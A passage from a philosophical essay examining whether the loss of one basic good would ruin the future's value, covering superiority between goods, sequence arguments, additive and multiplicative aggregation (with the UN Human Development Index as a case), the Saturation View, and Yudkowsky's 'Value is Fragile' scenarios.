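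This preserves weak superiority without making the value of B level off, but it gives little support to the idea that losing a good is a disaster. A world that loses its only A and gains a single B is no worse than before. If a world loses two As, it becomes worse however many Bs it gains, but the rule only ranks worlds, so we can't tell from it how much worse.

### The sequence argument

The result about neighbours is also the basis of an argument against superiority itself. Applied to Parfit's two futures, it goes like this:

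1. Suppose that the Century of Ecstasy is better than any length of drab life.
2. A series of possible lives leads from the ecstatic one to the drab one, and each year of each life is only slightly worse than a year of the life before.
3. So somewhere in the series, some number of years of one life is better than any number of years of the next.
4. But it is implausible that two such similar lives could differ in this way.
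5. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

Arrhenius finds this persuasive and Rabinowicz does not. They ended their joint 2005 article by leaving the question to the reader.

Arrhenius brings out the problem in another way. Suppose that ten excellent concerts are better than any number of concerts that are very slightly less good. Ten excellent concerts plus a thousand dull ones are better still, so they must be better than 1,010 of the slightly less good concerts. But moving from the first programme to the second would make ten concerts very slightly worse and a thousand much better. It is hard to believe that this isn't an improvement.

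Jensen replies that we can't count up the gains and losses one concert at a time, because that assumes Independence. If the ten excellent concerts are superior, no number of the others makes up for losing them, and there is no contradiction. But Jensen concedes that the value of the slightly less good concerts would have to level off extremely fast. That seems to me a good reason to doubt superiority between concerts this similar, even if nothing forces us to reject it.

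Those who want to keep superiority have several replies.

One response is to accept step 3 and deny that it is implausible. Jensen points out that weak superiority depends on what happens as units accumulate, not on how much better a single unit of one good is than a single unit of the other. Suppose each unit of a third good, C, adds 0.4, however many there are. One C is worse than one B, but three Cs are worth 1.2, which is better than any number of Bs, so C is weakly superior to B. Neighbouring goods in a sequence can therefore be very similar unit for unit, even though one is weakly superior to the other. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think this is more credible for some goods than for others. It is odd to say that enough pleasure of one intensity outranks any amount of very slightly milder pleasure, but this kind of claim is less odd if a good life depends on a list of different achievements.

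Another reply appeals to vagueness. Griffin thought that somewhere in the sequence of paintings, though at no exact point, we stop appreciating beauty and are left with "the kicks of kitsch". Mozaffar Qizilbash develops this idea in Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022). In the same book, Andersson uses it against Larry Temkin, who concluded from similar sequences, running from torture to mosquito bites, that "better than" is not transitive. Andersson argues that at some point two neighbouring pains differ in kind, so that a longer period of the milder one is not worse than a shorter period of the other, but that this point is indeterminate.

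For this to work, the indeterminacy would have to persist however much the quantity increased, since otherwise enough extra years would settle the comparison. Toby Handfield and Rabinowicz find that hard to accept. They also think it would be surprising for superiority to hold between two very similar neighbours, even if it were indeterminate which two. Andersson regards this as less bad than giving up transitivity. But vagueness seems to explain only why nobody can locate the break, which leaves its existence unexplained.

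Someone can also drop completeness. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that a weaker result still follows: for some good in the sequence, there is an amount such that no amount of the next good is *better*. The two neighbours might then be incommensurable. Chang suggests that they may be on a par and stay on a par however much of the lesser good we add. She admits that this is unusual, since when two careers are on a par, a large enough pay rise can normally make one better. Arrhenius, in Andersson and Herlitz's collection, calls such incommensurability "greedy". If we can't decide whether many small gains outweigh a few large losses, we would expect the decision to become easy once there are enough gains.

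Other replies change the logic of the steps. Hájek and Rabinowicz argue that some items in such a sequence are only almost better than the ones before, and "almost better" isn't transitive, so the steps don't establish how the first and last items compare. Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, supposes that claims about value can be true to a degree, such as 0.85. The sequence argument is then valid on strong versions of transitivity and invalid on weaker ones, and Knutsson tentatively suggests that most of the strong versions are intuitively problematic.

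The reply most relevant to lost goods comes from Erik Carlson, whom Knutsson quotes in the 2016 essay. Carlson thinks a life can have very high welfare only if it contains all or most of the basic goods to some degree. On his view, adding more pleasure to a life that contains only pleasure keeps improving it but never makes it excellent. That would require adding a new kind of good, and Carlson argues that this step can't be arbitrarily small. If so, no series of slight worsenings leads from an excellent life to one with only pleasure, and step 2 is false.

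Carlson may be right about lives. For music, though, the first trace seemed to matter much less than what came after, and a similar doubt applies to any good whose first trace is barely noticeable. Carlson's reply also depends on the value of having many kinds of good together, which isn't the same as one good outranking another.

### How much value the higher good carries

Even if one good outranks any amount of another, losing it need not make a future nearly worthless. Let A be worth 2 in total, and let the value of B approach 1 as its amount grows, without ever reaching it. A then outranks any amount of B. A future with both goods can be worth nearly 3, and without A it can still be worth nearly 1, about a third as much.

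With more goods, the loss may be smaller still. Suppose there are four lesser goods, each with a value that approaches 1, and A is superior to each of them. All five goods together are worth up to 6, so a future without A may keep about two-thirds of the full value. The four lesser goods in abundance are also better than a more modest future that contains A and very little else, because together they can be worth nearly 4. Showing that a good outranks each of the others individually therefore does not show that it outranks all of them together.

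If A were worth 1,000 instead of 2, its loss would be nearly total. But that would be because of how much A was worth, which we can't infer from superiority alone.

Strong superiority guarantees a near-total loss if A is *infinitely* more valuable than B, as it must be if values simply add up. But infinite value has strange consequences. Two infinitely valuable friendships would be worth no more than one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also note that, if lotteries are valued in the usual way, a one-in-a-million chance of an infinitely valuable prize would be as good as a certainty of getting it.

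We can avoid these problems by recording the two goods separately and comparing the higher one first, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter. We compare the cakes only if the friendships are equal, so two friendships and four cakes are better than one friendship and five thousand cakes. Philosophers call this a lexical ordering. It ranks any friendless future below any future with a friend, but because it has no single scale, we can't use it to calculate what percentage of its value the friendless future has lost.

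Jensen shows that one good can be superior to another within a single life without being superior across a population, contrary to Griffin's conjecture. No life with only Bs is as good as a life with two As. But if the value of a population is the sum of the values of its lives, 130 people with four Bs each (about 122 in total) are better than 100 people with two As each (120). Someone can therefore prefer the Century of Ecstasy for themselves and still think that a large enough population living on muzak and potatoes would be better than a small ecstatic one.

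Jonathan Glover and Parfit have suggested a principle that would rule this out. Glover proposed that if people's lives lack certain qualities, no number of extra worthwhile lives without those qualities can make up for their absence. In Parfit's version, a change that brings a great net benefit may still be for the worse if it means losing one of the best things in life.

This principle is very close to step 3 of the argument for fragility. But Glover and Parfit present it as a separate claim, and it doesn't follow from incommensurability. Jensen objects that total welfare grows without limit as the number of people increases, so a life with just enough of these qualities would have to be infinitely better than a life that falls just short. And even if the principle is true, a change for the worse may be small.

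### Superiority runs one way

If A is superior to B, then B is not superior to A. This is obvious for strong superiority. For weak superiority, suppose that some number of As, say ten, is better than any number of Bs, and that some number of Bs, say twenty, is better than any number of As. Then ten As are better than twenty Bs, and twenty Bs are better than ten As, which is impossible.

Superiority therefore can't explain why losing *any* one of several goods would be fatal. If friendship outranks any amount of knowledge, then no amount of knowledge may make up for losing friendship. But then knowledge doesn't outrank friendship, and enough extra friendship may well make up for losing knowledge. At most one good can outrank all the others. *Value is Fragile* makes its claim about more than one dimension of value, so at least one of them would need another explanation.

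The loss of any one of several goods can be impossible to make up for even if none of them outranks another. Suppose there are ten goods, and adding more of each raises its value towards 1 without ever reaching it. Each is currently worth 0.9, so together they are worth 9. If one disappears, no amount of the other nine can make up for it, because their total value will always be less than 9. But with enough of them, the total comes as close to 9 as we like, so the remaining loss can be tiny.

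Which good is superior can also depend on what people already have. In an appendix to *Millian Superiorities*, Broome and Rabinowicz define one good as superior to another at a given starting point if any improvement in the first is better than any change in the second. In their example, any improvement in nourishment may be better than any amount of entertainment when food is scarce, but when food is abundant, any improvement in entertainment may be better than any amount of extra food. At any given starting point, though, only one of the two goods can be superior to the other.

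This could help a defender of fragility, since each good might become superior in just those futures that lack it. Novelty, for example, might outrank everything else in a future without novelty. But this kind of superiority is about which improvement would be best, not how much value a future already has. A well-fed person with nothing to do may gain more from a pack of cards than from any amount of extra food, but lacking the cards doesn't make their life nearly worthless.

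## Checking how the goods combine into a whole

Suppose that every future has a precise value, so that we can rank any two, and that no good is worth more than every possible amount of another. The loss of one good may still be impossible to make up for, because of how the goods combine. For example, more boats may help a fishing village catch more fish, but if there are no fish left in the sea, no number of boats can make up for their loss.

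### Adding, with and without limits

The simplest way to combine goods is to add up their values. If five goods contribute 20 points each to a future worth 100, a future that lacks one of them is worth 80. With ten equal goods, it would be worth 90. In general, losing one of N equal goods removes 1/N of the total, so each loss matters less when there are more goods. A pluralist who adds up values therefore has less to fear from losing a good than a monist, who recognizes only one.

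The goods may be unequal; friendship, for example, might contribute 60 of 100 points and four other goods 10 each. But if values simply add up, two goods can't both account for more than half the total, so Yudkowsky can't be right that more than one good is indispensable.

A loss is also easy to make up for if the other goods can grow. When one of the five equal goods disappears, raising each of the other four from 20 points to 25 brings the total back to 100.

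Making up for a lost good is harder if each good has a limit, like the ten goods whose values could only approach 1. In an exam with five papers worth 20 marks each, a student who misses one can't score more than 80, however well they do in the other four. If goods combine like this and the others are already at their limits, nothing can make up for the missing one, but its loss lowers the total by only a fifth. In that case, step 3 of the argument for fragility is true and step 4 is false.

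The effect of losing a good depends on what the limit applies to. If each of the five goods could supply 30 points but no future can be worth more than 100 in total, a future without one of them can still reach the limit, because the other four can supply 120 points. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly argue in their Forethought essay, *No Easy Eutopia*, that if total value has a ceiling, a civilisation that uses its resources inefficiently can compensate by using more of them.

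They also describe how ceilings can make a future fragile. Suppose that good things and bad things have separate ceilings of the same size, and that a single solar system full of happy people gets at least halfway to the ceiling for good things. Then a solar system's worth of bad things gets at least halfway to the other ceiling. A civilisation spread over 10^22 stars would contain that much if just one part in 10^22 of it were bad. The good things would already be near their own ceiling and could not grow to outweigh this, so the civilisation would achieve less than half of its potential value. But this future is spoiled by the presence of something bad, and the absence of a good might do much less damage.

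### Multiplying

Suppose instead that we score each of five goods from 0 to 1 and multiply the scores. If four goods score 1 and the fifth scores 0.01, the average is 0.80, but the product is 0.01, so a single flaw removes 99% of the future's value.

The result is the same whichever of the five goods has the low score. Two goods can't each be superior to the other, so superiority can't make each of several goods indispensable, but multiplying their scores can. Goods that combine in this way are *complementary*, meaning that each adds more value the more there is of the others.

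Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may work like this. Besides their future of identical lives, they mention one full of engineered drones that are happy and very diverse, which could fall far short of the ideal because the drones lack autonomy. They illustrate the idea with a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

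The average factor score is 0.5 however many factors there are. But the expected value of the future is 0.5 multiplied by itself N times, or 2^(−N), which shrinks quickly as N grows. For five factors, we can compare their figures with what we would get by averaging the same scores:

| | Multiplying the five scores | Averaging the five scores |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 75th centile | 0.034 | 0.59 |
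| 99.9th centile | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The expected value is more than half that of the luckiest one in a thousand futures if we average the goods' scores, but about a fifteenth if we multiply them.

These figures are little help in judging a future that lacks just one good, because most futures in the model do badly on several factors. Five scores of 0.5, for example, multiply to 0.03. A better illustration is a list of six scores in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the series that includes the essay: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78 and their product is 0.021. The five scores other than 0.03 multiply to 0.71, so the product is low almost entirely because of that one score.

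The model also assumes that the factors vary independently. If wiser civilisations tended to do better on every factor, very good futures would be much more common. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same score, the expected value is 1/6 instead of 1/32. Such correlation affects how likely a good future is, but not how much value a future loses when it lacks one of the goods.

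Whether the other goods can make up for the loss depends on whether their scores are capped. In the example with four scores of 1 and one of 0.01, they can't compensate if 1 is the maximum. If they can grow without limit, a hundredfold increase in any one of them brings the product back to 1, as does raising all four to about 3.2. But if the missing good scores exactly zero, the product stays at zero however high the other scores are. Multiplying the scores therefore supports the claim that *no amount* of the other goods would be enough only if their scores are capped or the missing good scores exactly zero.

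Multiplication doesn't guarantee a large loss either. Losing music might multiply the value of a future by 0.9, reducing it by only 10%. Ten losses of this size would still leave about 35% of the original value. To establish the fragility thesis, someone has to show both that the values of goods multiply together and that the factor for a missing good is close to zero.

### Rules in between

Economists have a formula that covers a whole range of rules between these. For two equally important goods in amounts a and b, it is:

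V = [(a^r + b^r) / 2]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one good can take the place of the other. As σ becomes very large, V approaches the ordinary average of a and b. As σ approaches 1, V approaches their geometric mean, √(ab). As σ approaches 0, V approaches the smaller of the two.

If σ is 0.5, V is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). Suppose we start with one unit of each good, so that V is 1. If a falls to 0.6, we can bring V back to 1 by raising b to 3. But if a falls to 0.4, V stays below 2a, which is now 0.8, however much b we add, so the loss can't be compensated even though 40% of a is left.

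The same formula works for five goods. In the table below, four goods score 1 and the fifth is scarce or absent:

| Rule | σ | Value if the fifth good scores 0.01 | Value if it scores 0 | Could unlimited amounts of the others make up for its absence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | Infinite | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes |
| An intermediate rule | 2 | 0.67 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | No |
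| Harmonic mean | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | No |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | No |

When σ is just above 1, losing one good can remove nearly all of a future's value, but more of the other goods can still make up for the loss. At σ = 1.1, a future without the fifth good keeps only about 9% of its value, and a twelvefold increase in the other four more than restores it. With addition and caps, by contrast, the loss was small but nothing could make up for it.

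With five goods, the geometric mean is the fifth root of the product, so the two rules rank every pair of futures in the same order. Adding up the logarithms of the scores also gives that order, as long as none of the scores is zero. But the rules differ on how much value a future has lost. If four goods score 1 and the fifth scores 0.01, the loss is 99% under the product and about 60% under the geometric mean. So even a complete ranking of futures doesn't establish whether a flawed one has lost nearly everything.

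### How the United Nations combines health, schooling and income

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had to choose between these rules for its Human Development Index (HDI), which ranks countries by life expectancy, schooling and income. UNDP scores each of the three from 0 to 1. Until 2010, the index was the ordinary average of the scores, and since then it has been their geometric mean. UNDP still publishes the index, and its *Human Development Report 2026* shows that the world's score rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with annual rises of about 0.005 before 2020.

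For many countries, using a geometric mean instead of an ordinary average makes little difference to the overall score. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* give the example of Benin, which scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean is 0.515, and the ordinary average would be 0.525.

UNDP made the change because, under the old rule, a country could make up for any shortfall in one dimension with a large enough gain in another. Writing for UNDP in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez (2010) explained that under the new rule, a country benefits more from improving a dimension when its level in that dimension is lower, which rewards balanced development. An oil-rich state with poor schools and hospitals now scores lower than it would have under the old rule.

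Anand's *Recasting Human Development Measures* (2018) recommended returning from the geometric mean to the ordinary average. Anand showed that the geometric mean can miss a change in one dimension, although UNDP had said that it would not let changes in any dimension "go unnoticed". If a country scores 0.5 for health, 0.4 for schooling and 0 for income, raising its health score to 0.8 lifts the ordinary average from 0.3 to 0.4 but leaves the geometric mean at zero.

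Real countries came close to this. In the 2010 report, Zimbabwe's income was $176 a head, just above the $163 that counted as zero, and its HDI was the lowest in the world. Anand cites the economist Martin Ravallion's calculation that, with income and schooling unchanged, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country. The highest life expectancy at the time was Japan's, at 83.2 years, so other goods could have made up for Zimbabwe's low income in the formula but not in practice.

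Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, also worked out how much extra income would make up for losing a year of life expectancy. The amount was 51 cents per person per year in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The index therefore valued a year of life over 17,000 times more in the richest country than in the poorest, though average income was only 460 times higher. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion suspects that most users of the index wouldn't realise how far the new rule had reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries.

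In reply to similar criticism, Rodríguez said that the index measures people's capabilities, not the value of their lives, and that the new rule had only a small effect on Africa's overall position. Sub-Saharan Africa's score was 62.3% of the world's under the new rule, and would have been 64.1% under the old one. But an average can hide large effects on the countries at the bottom. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) isolated the effect of the new rule and found that it substantially lowered the scores of low-scoring countries.

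*On Human Development Indicators* (Fleurbaey 2018) gives the best defence of the new rule. An extra year of life is better for someone who is healthy and has enough to live on than for someone who is ill and destitute, so it makes sense for a year to add more to the index in Italy than in Zimbabwe. Saving lives in Zimbabwe needn't matter less, because we can give priority to people who are worse off when we compare countries. The index measures only how well each country is doing, and its readers decide how much priority to give the worse off.

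Fleurbaey agrees with Anand that the choice of zero is important. If UNDP had set the zero for income at $100 instead of $163 in 2010, Zimbabwe's income score would have risen from about 0.01 to 0.08 and its HDI would have nearly doubled, even though nothing in Zimbabwe would have changed. Fleurbaey would set zero at the point where one dimension is so catastrophic that the others no longer matter. Being unable to read is not that catastrophic, since people who never went to school can have rich lives and have usually learned a great deal from their families. He therefore proposes adding a constant to everyone's years of schooling.

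To multiply basic goods such as novelty, friendship and happiness, we also need to decide what level of novelty counts as zero. We can't simply give a future with no novelty a score of zero, because that would assume such a future is worthless, which is what the argument was supposed to show. If a future with no novelty is more like the life of a person who can't read, its novelty score should be well above zero.

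We also have to decide which goods to multiply. UNDP measures schooling by the years adults have completed and the years children can expect. It takes the ordinary average of the two before combining the result with health and income, so a country can make up for a shortfall in one with the other. We could likewise average music with four other arts to get a score for beauty. If music then disappeared while the other four arts were at their best, the score for beauty would fall from 1 to 0.8. The future would lose a fifth of its value, even with beauty multiplied by friendship and knowledge. If music were instead a separate factor, the future might lose all its value. A claim that goods multiply therefore needs a principled way to decide which goods count as separate.

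### What could show that basic goods multiply

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer two analogies. One is wealth, which is distributed roughly as we would expect if it were the product of several factors. Among people who care a lot about becoming rich, those who do well on every factor, including luck, end up hundreds of times wealthier than those who do well on most. But this is evidence about what causes wealth, and it doesn't tell us how to combine goods that people want for their own sake. A talented founder with no investors may earn nothing because talent and investment work together to produce income.

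Their other analogy is closer. Someone may have good relationships, material comfort and excellent physical health, but have severe depression. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this person's overall wellbeing might be much closer to a typical life's than to the best lives'. That is plausible, but a typical life is not nearly worthless, and addition can also explain the loss. Depression is bad in itself, and it makes friends, food and work harder to enjoy. If it takes 20 points directly and reduces three other goods by 15 points each, the person loses 65 points out of 100 without any multiplication.

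A fairer test is a case where someone lacks one good while everything else stays the same. Some people have never been able to enjoy music, and many of them have friends, interesting work and happy families. If a life's value were a product in which music had its own factor, and that factor were nearly zero without music, their lives would be nearly worthless. Hardly anyone believes that, which is some evidence against multiplying the values of goods within a life. It is weaker evidence about whole futures, since these people live in a world where others can enjoy music.

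Some goods seem to multiply, but in the following examples we are multiplying an amount by the value of each unit, as when we multiply the number of apples by the price of each. Fleurbaey gives the example of a formula, common in economics, in which the value of a life is its length times its quality per year. The total is zero if either the length or the quality is zero. Length is how much of the quality there is, not a separate good that we combine with it. Total utilitarianism, which Moorhouse and MacAskill also cite, has the same structure, because total wellbeing is the number of people times their average wellbeing.

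So we can't infer from such cases that the values of friendship and knowledge multiply. To find out, we could compare four futures that combine a lot or a little friendship with a lot or a little knowledge. If the values add, the extra friendship is worth the same at both levels of knowledge. If they multiply, doubling the knowledge doubles the value of the extra friendship.

This test is hard to carry out. Ranking the four futures isn't enough, because the product of two scores gives the same ranking as the sum of their logarithms. We would have to judge how much better one future is than another, perhaps by using gambles, as Moorhouse and MacAskill do to measure value. We would also have to test cases where one good is almost absent, because the rules disagree most there. In the middling cases we know best, the rules may give nearly the same answer, as with Benin's HDI.

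Economists disagree about a similar question, whether other goods can make up for the loss of nature. Supporters of *weak sustainability* think that machines, buildings and knowledge can replace natural resources, while supporters of *strong sustainability* think that some of nature has no substitute. *How Substitutable is Natural Capital?* (Markandya and Pedroso, 2005) uses a version of the constant-elasticity formula to estimate how far other inputs can replace resources such as land and energy in generating income. This is possible because income can be measured independently of the formula. We have no independent measure of the value of a future, so we can't check a rule for combining goods in the same way.

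Even with good data, how well goods substitute for one another now may be a poor guide to how well they will later. Neumayer (2025), in *Resources, the environment, and economic growth*, argues that the dispute over sustainability depends on beliefs about future substitution and technical progress that nobody can falsify. Claims about a future without any novelty may be even harder to test, because nobody has experienced anything like it.

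We can still test a rule as Ravallion tested the HDI, by asking whether we accept the trade-offs it implies. Suppose a rule multiplies the scores for five goods, and a future scores zero for novelty. The product is then zero whatever the other scores are, so curing every disease in that future, or giving friends to everyone who is lonely, wouldn't make it any better, and losing all its friendship, knowledge and happiness wouldn't make it any worse. This is hard to reconcile with the view that these goods are worth having for their own sake.

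A defender of multiplication could give the future a novelty score of 0.01 instead of zero. Extra friendship would then make it better, but only by a hundredth as much as in a future with full novelty. The defender might reply that friendships are shallower when nothing new ever happens. If so, the friendship score is already lower, and multiplying by the low novelty score as well risks counting the same loss twice.

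Addition can allow for this kind of dependence. If dancing, festivals and opera all need music, a world that loses music loses them too, and we can subtract the value of each. The total loss may be very large if most other goods depend on the missing one, but to establish that, we would have to check how much of each would be left.

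## Judging a future that lacks one good

A world without music would lose dancing and opera too, but most people would still be glad to live in it. The losses that Yudkowsky describes in *Value is Fragile* seem much worse. In each case, a powerful mind shares nearly all human values but leaves one out, and then shapes the whole future:

- One mind doesn't care about novelty, so it replays a single superb experience until the end of time.
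- Another wants the feelings people enjoy, but doesn't care whether there is anything real behind them. It feels as if it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, and it has done none of these things.
- A third places no value on conscious experience. It keeps making real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible.)

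Each of these futures is worse than the same future with the missing good added. But a world without one minor folk song is also worse than the same world with it, so this comparison can't show that a loss is a disaster. A more revealing comparison is with a much smaller future that has some of every good. In this modest future, ten billion people go on living good but ordinary lives on Earth for another thousand years, and then humanity painlessly dies out. Yudkowsky's futures may fill billions of galaxies, so if the modest one is still better, the missing good must matter a great deal.

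### Replaying one experience

Most people would probably rank the endless replay below the modest future and wouldn't find the comparison difficult. If so, incommensurability can't explain their ranking.

Some people disagree with the verdict. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith mentions friends whose values allow for endlessly repeating the best experience. On Rabinowicz's account, if their preference and the usual one are both reasonable, the two futures are on a par and the replay isn't worse. So anyone who thinks the replay is nearly worthless has to say these friends are making a mistake.

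If a billion replays of an experience leave someone unimpressed, another billion probably won't change their mind. This suggests that the value of repeating an experience has a cap.

MacAskill and Christian Tarsney develop this idea in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). On this view, an experience adds less value if many very similar ones already exist, and the total value from any one kind cannot exceed a fixed limit. MacAskill compares the possible kinds of experience to points on a colour wheel lit by many tiny lamps. Each experience sends current to the lamps near its own colour, but a patch that is already bright hardly gets brighter.

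Some invented numbers illustrate how much difference this makes. Suppose that n experiences of one kind are worth n/(n + 1,000), so that a thousand of them are worth 0.5, half the limit of 1. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why there should be a limit, since a logarithm also gives diminishing returns but grows without limit. The last column therefore uses ln(1 + n/1,000).

| What the future contains | Value with a limit | Value with a logarithm |
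|---|---|---|
| A million copies of one experience | 0.999 | 6.9 |
| Two million copies of one experience | 0.9995 | 7.6 |
| A thousand copies each of a thousand kinds | 500 | 693 |

If the value of repetition approaches a limit, the million copies are worth 0.2% as much as the same number of varied experiences, and doubling the copies adds almost nothing. If the value grows logarithmically, they are worth 1% as much. Copies could then match the value of the varied experiences in principle, but it would take about 10^304 of them, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So the reader's objection affects whether *any* amount of repetition could be enough, but no achievable amount is enough in either case.

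Capped value can therefore explain a near-total loss. But the repetitive future in this example lacks 999 of a thousand kinds of experience, not just one good. The explanation also doesn't depend on pluralism about basic goods, since a hedonist could accept it by saying that each kind of pleasure has its own limit.

Many theories of population ethics conflict with this explanation, and MacAskill shows why by comparing two worlds of the same size. In the first, everyone lives a very good life and all the lives are different. In the second, everyone lives a copy of the best of those lives.

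1. Raise every life in the varied world to the level of the best one. The result is better, because some people gain and nobody loses.
2. The improved world has the same number of people at each level of welfare as the world of copies, so the two are equally good.
3. So the world of copies is better than the original varied world.

To avoid this conclusion, MacAskill rejects step 2, denying that only levels of welfare matter. Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the copies to the varied lives makes particular people worse off without benefiting anyone. In *The Saturation View: some responses*, MacAskill replies that the same objection would rule out valuing art or nature for its own sake. Also, someone who chooses a varied life over endless repetition of its best moment makes some moments less good, but may still have a better life.

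The comparison with a single life is persuasive, since few people would choose to relive one moment forever, even if they could never get bored. But we might dislike repetition because variety is useful. *The Reified Referent* suggests that variety may be valuable only as a means, for example because it encourages exploration. If so, a civilisation with nothing left to find out would lose little by repeating itself.

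Another critic, in Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, objects to putting every kind of experience on one map and adding up the scores. The critic thinks people discover what is worth caring about by living, and that no planner could work it out for them. Someone who believes that joy and awe share no unit of value has a further reason to distrust the total.

On the Saturation View, the replay's falling far short of the best possible future doesn't show that it is *worthless*. MacAskill points out that even a joyful and very diverse future could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its lives were recognisably human, because so many other kinds of life would be missing. Such a future could still be wonderful. To conclude that the replay is worthless, we need the separate judgement that it is also worse than the modest future.

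### Pleasant feelings with nothing behind them

The mind that only feels as if it has made discoveries and found love lacks a single value, and has therefore lost friendship, love, knowledge and achievement. You can't be friends with someone who doesn't exist, or know something that isn't true. The mind still has the pleasure of seeming to have these goods.

Yudkowsky calls this future repetitive because the mind only *feels* that it is encountering new things. But a mind that enjoys a million different imaginary discoveries is having a million different experiences. The Saturation View usually assigns value to experiences, so it could rate this future very highly, and capped value doesn't explain what is wrong with such a future.

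How we judge a future that lacks one good depends heavily on what makes a life go well. In the Forethought essay *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no real autonomy and never grow. If knowledge and friendship matter for their own sake, this future might lose almost everything of value. If only conscious experience matters, a future of rich human lives could be tragic instead, because it would use up resources that could have supported far more bliss.

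A pluralist who counts pleasure as a basic good can't easily say that billions of galaxies full of it are worth almost nothing. They could say that pleasure only has value when it is a response to something real, so enjoying an imaginary friendship is worth nothing. That would explain a total loss of value, but it would do so by denying that the pleasure is good, whether or not pleasure and friendship are commensurable.

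If the pleasure does have value, people may struggle to compare the enormous amount of happiness in this future with some real friendships in the modest one. If neither future seems better, even after a slight increase in the happiness, the small-improvement argument suggests that they are incommensurable. In that case, the deluded future is not worse than the modest one, and it would be wrong to call it almost worthless by comparison.

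Now suppose the delusion isn't quite complete. The future contains 10^22 happy minds, and one in a billion of them has real friends and makes real discoveries. That is still ten trillion minds, far more than all the people who would ever live in the modest future. If their lives are at least as good as the lives there, this future has more of every good, so it is hard to deny that it is better, unless delusions are bad in themselves or what matters is how good the average life is. A strong reaction against a future with *none* of a good therefore doesn't imply that we should react almost as strongly to one where the good is extremely rare, because in a future this large even a tiny proportion can be an enormous amount.

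### Discoveries that nobody experiences

The future without consciousness seems the easiest of the three to judge. Most people would rank it far below the modest future, and another trillion discoveries that nobody enjoyed wouldn't change their minds. Yudkowsky thinks a universe with nobody to witness it might as well not exist.

One explanation is that consciousness outranks any amount of the other goods. If so, an enormous future would be extremely good even if its inhabitants were conscious only of a faint hum, felt neither pleasure nor pain, had no friends and never learned anything. But that future seems hardly better than an empty universe.

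It makes more sense to see consciousness as a condition of other goods than as a good that outranks them. In a house, the lights, fridge and television all depend on electricity, which is not itself an appliance. Similarly, there can't be pleasure without consciousness, and it is hard to see how there could be friendship or love. If every good depends on consciousness, a future without it has no value.

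This also explains why more of the other goods wouldn't help. If those goods depend on consciousness, a future without it lacks them too, not just one good as we first supposed, and there is nothing left to increase. A hedonist would reach the same conclusion, so the explanation doesn't require more than one basic good, let alone incommensurable ones.

People can disagree about how far value depends on consciousness. Someone might think that a proof or a beautiful landscape has value even if nobody is aware of it. Carlsmith also knows people who are sympathetic to the idea that consciousness is a kind of illusion, and who are much less sure than Yudkowsky that moral importance depends on it. If value doesn't depend entirely on consciousness, a future without it may still be worth something, and more discoveries might improve that future.

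### Measuring the loss with a gamble

With Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, we can measure how much of its value a future has lost, as well as rank it below the modest one. The scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for a best feasible future. A future has value p if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that leads to a best feasible future with probability p and otherwise to extinction.

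If you think the endless replay has lost 99% of its value, you must also think it is no better than a gamble with a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of the best feasible future. Some people who find the replay dull might hesitate to accept this, which would show that they don't think it is nearly worthless.

This doesn't mean anyone ought to take the gamble. As the notes to the Forethought essay explain, you could think an outcome is better and still think it wrong to impose such a large risk on other people.

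A very low score doesn't always mean that a future is bad or dull, because the score is relative to the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the view that value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use. On that view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value if the other galaxies weren't put to very good use. That society would have lost nearly all the possible value, but nobody would call it worthless. The modest future would score even lower. So the gamble measure may support the claim that a future has lost nearly all the value it could have had, without supporting Yudkowsky's claim that it contains almost nothing of worth.

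The measure also depends on being able to rank every pair of prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. In the notes to the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a "very substantive assumption" and say that further work could examine what happens if many futures can't be ranked. They leave out views that can't assign comparable amounts of value to different futures, though MacAskill's *Better Futures* makes clear that they don't think those views are unreasonable.

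They also assume *continuity*, which means that for each future between extinction and the best future, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. This rules out views on which one good has absolute priority over the rest. If friendship has that priority, any chance of a future with friends, even one in a trillion, is better than a guaranteed pleasant future without them. The friendless future would be better than extinction, yet worth less than any positive fraction of the full future. This extreme fragility would come from a definite ranking rather than from incommensurability.

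### Without a complete ranking

We can use the earlier range of exchange rates, from 2 to 50, to see what happens when some futures have no ranking. Suppose a full future contains one unit of a good and ten units of everything else, and extinction is worth zero. Measured in units of everything else, the full future is worth 12 at the lowest rate and 60 at the highest.

| Future | Value at a rate of 2 | Value at a rate of 50 |
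|---|---|---|
| Full future | 12 | 60 |
| Without the good | 10 (83% of full value) | 10 (17%) |
| Without the good, but with the rest tripled | 30 (250%) | 30 (50%) |

The future without the good has lost most of its value at rates above 10 but not at rates below 10. If all the rates are admissible, we can't say overall that most of the value has gone or that most of it remains. If the range reflects vagueness in the word "better", it is indeterminate whether most of the value has gone.

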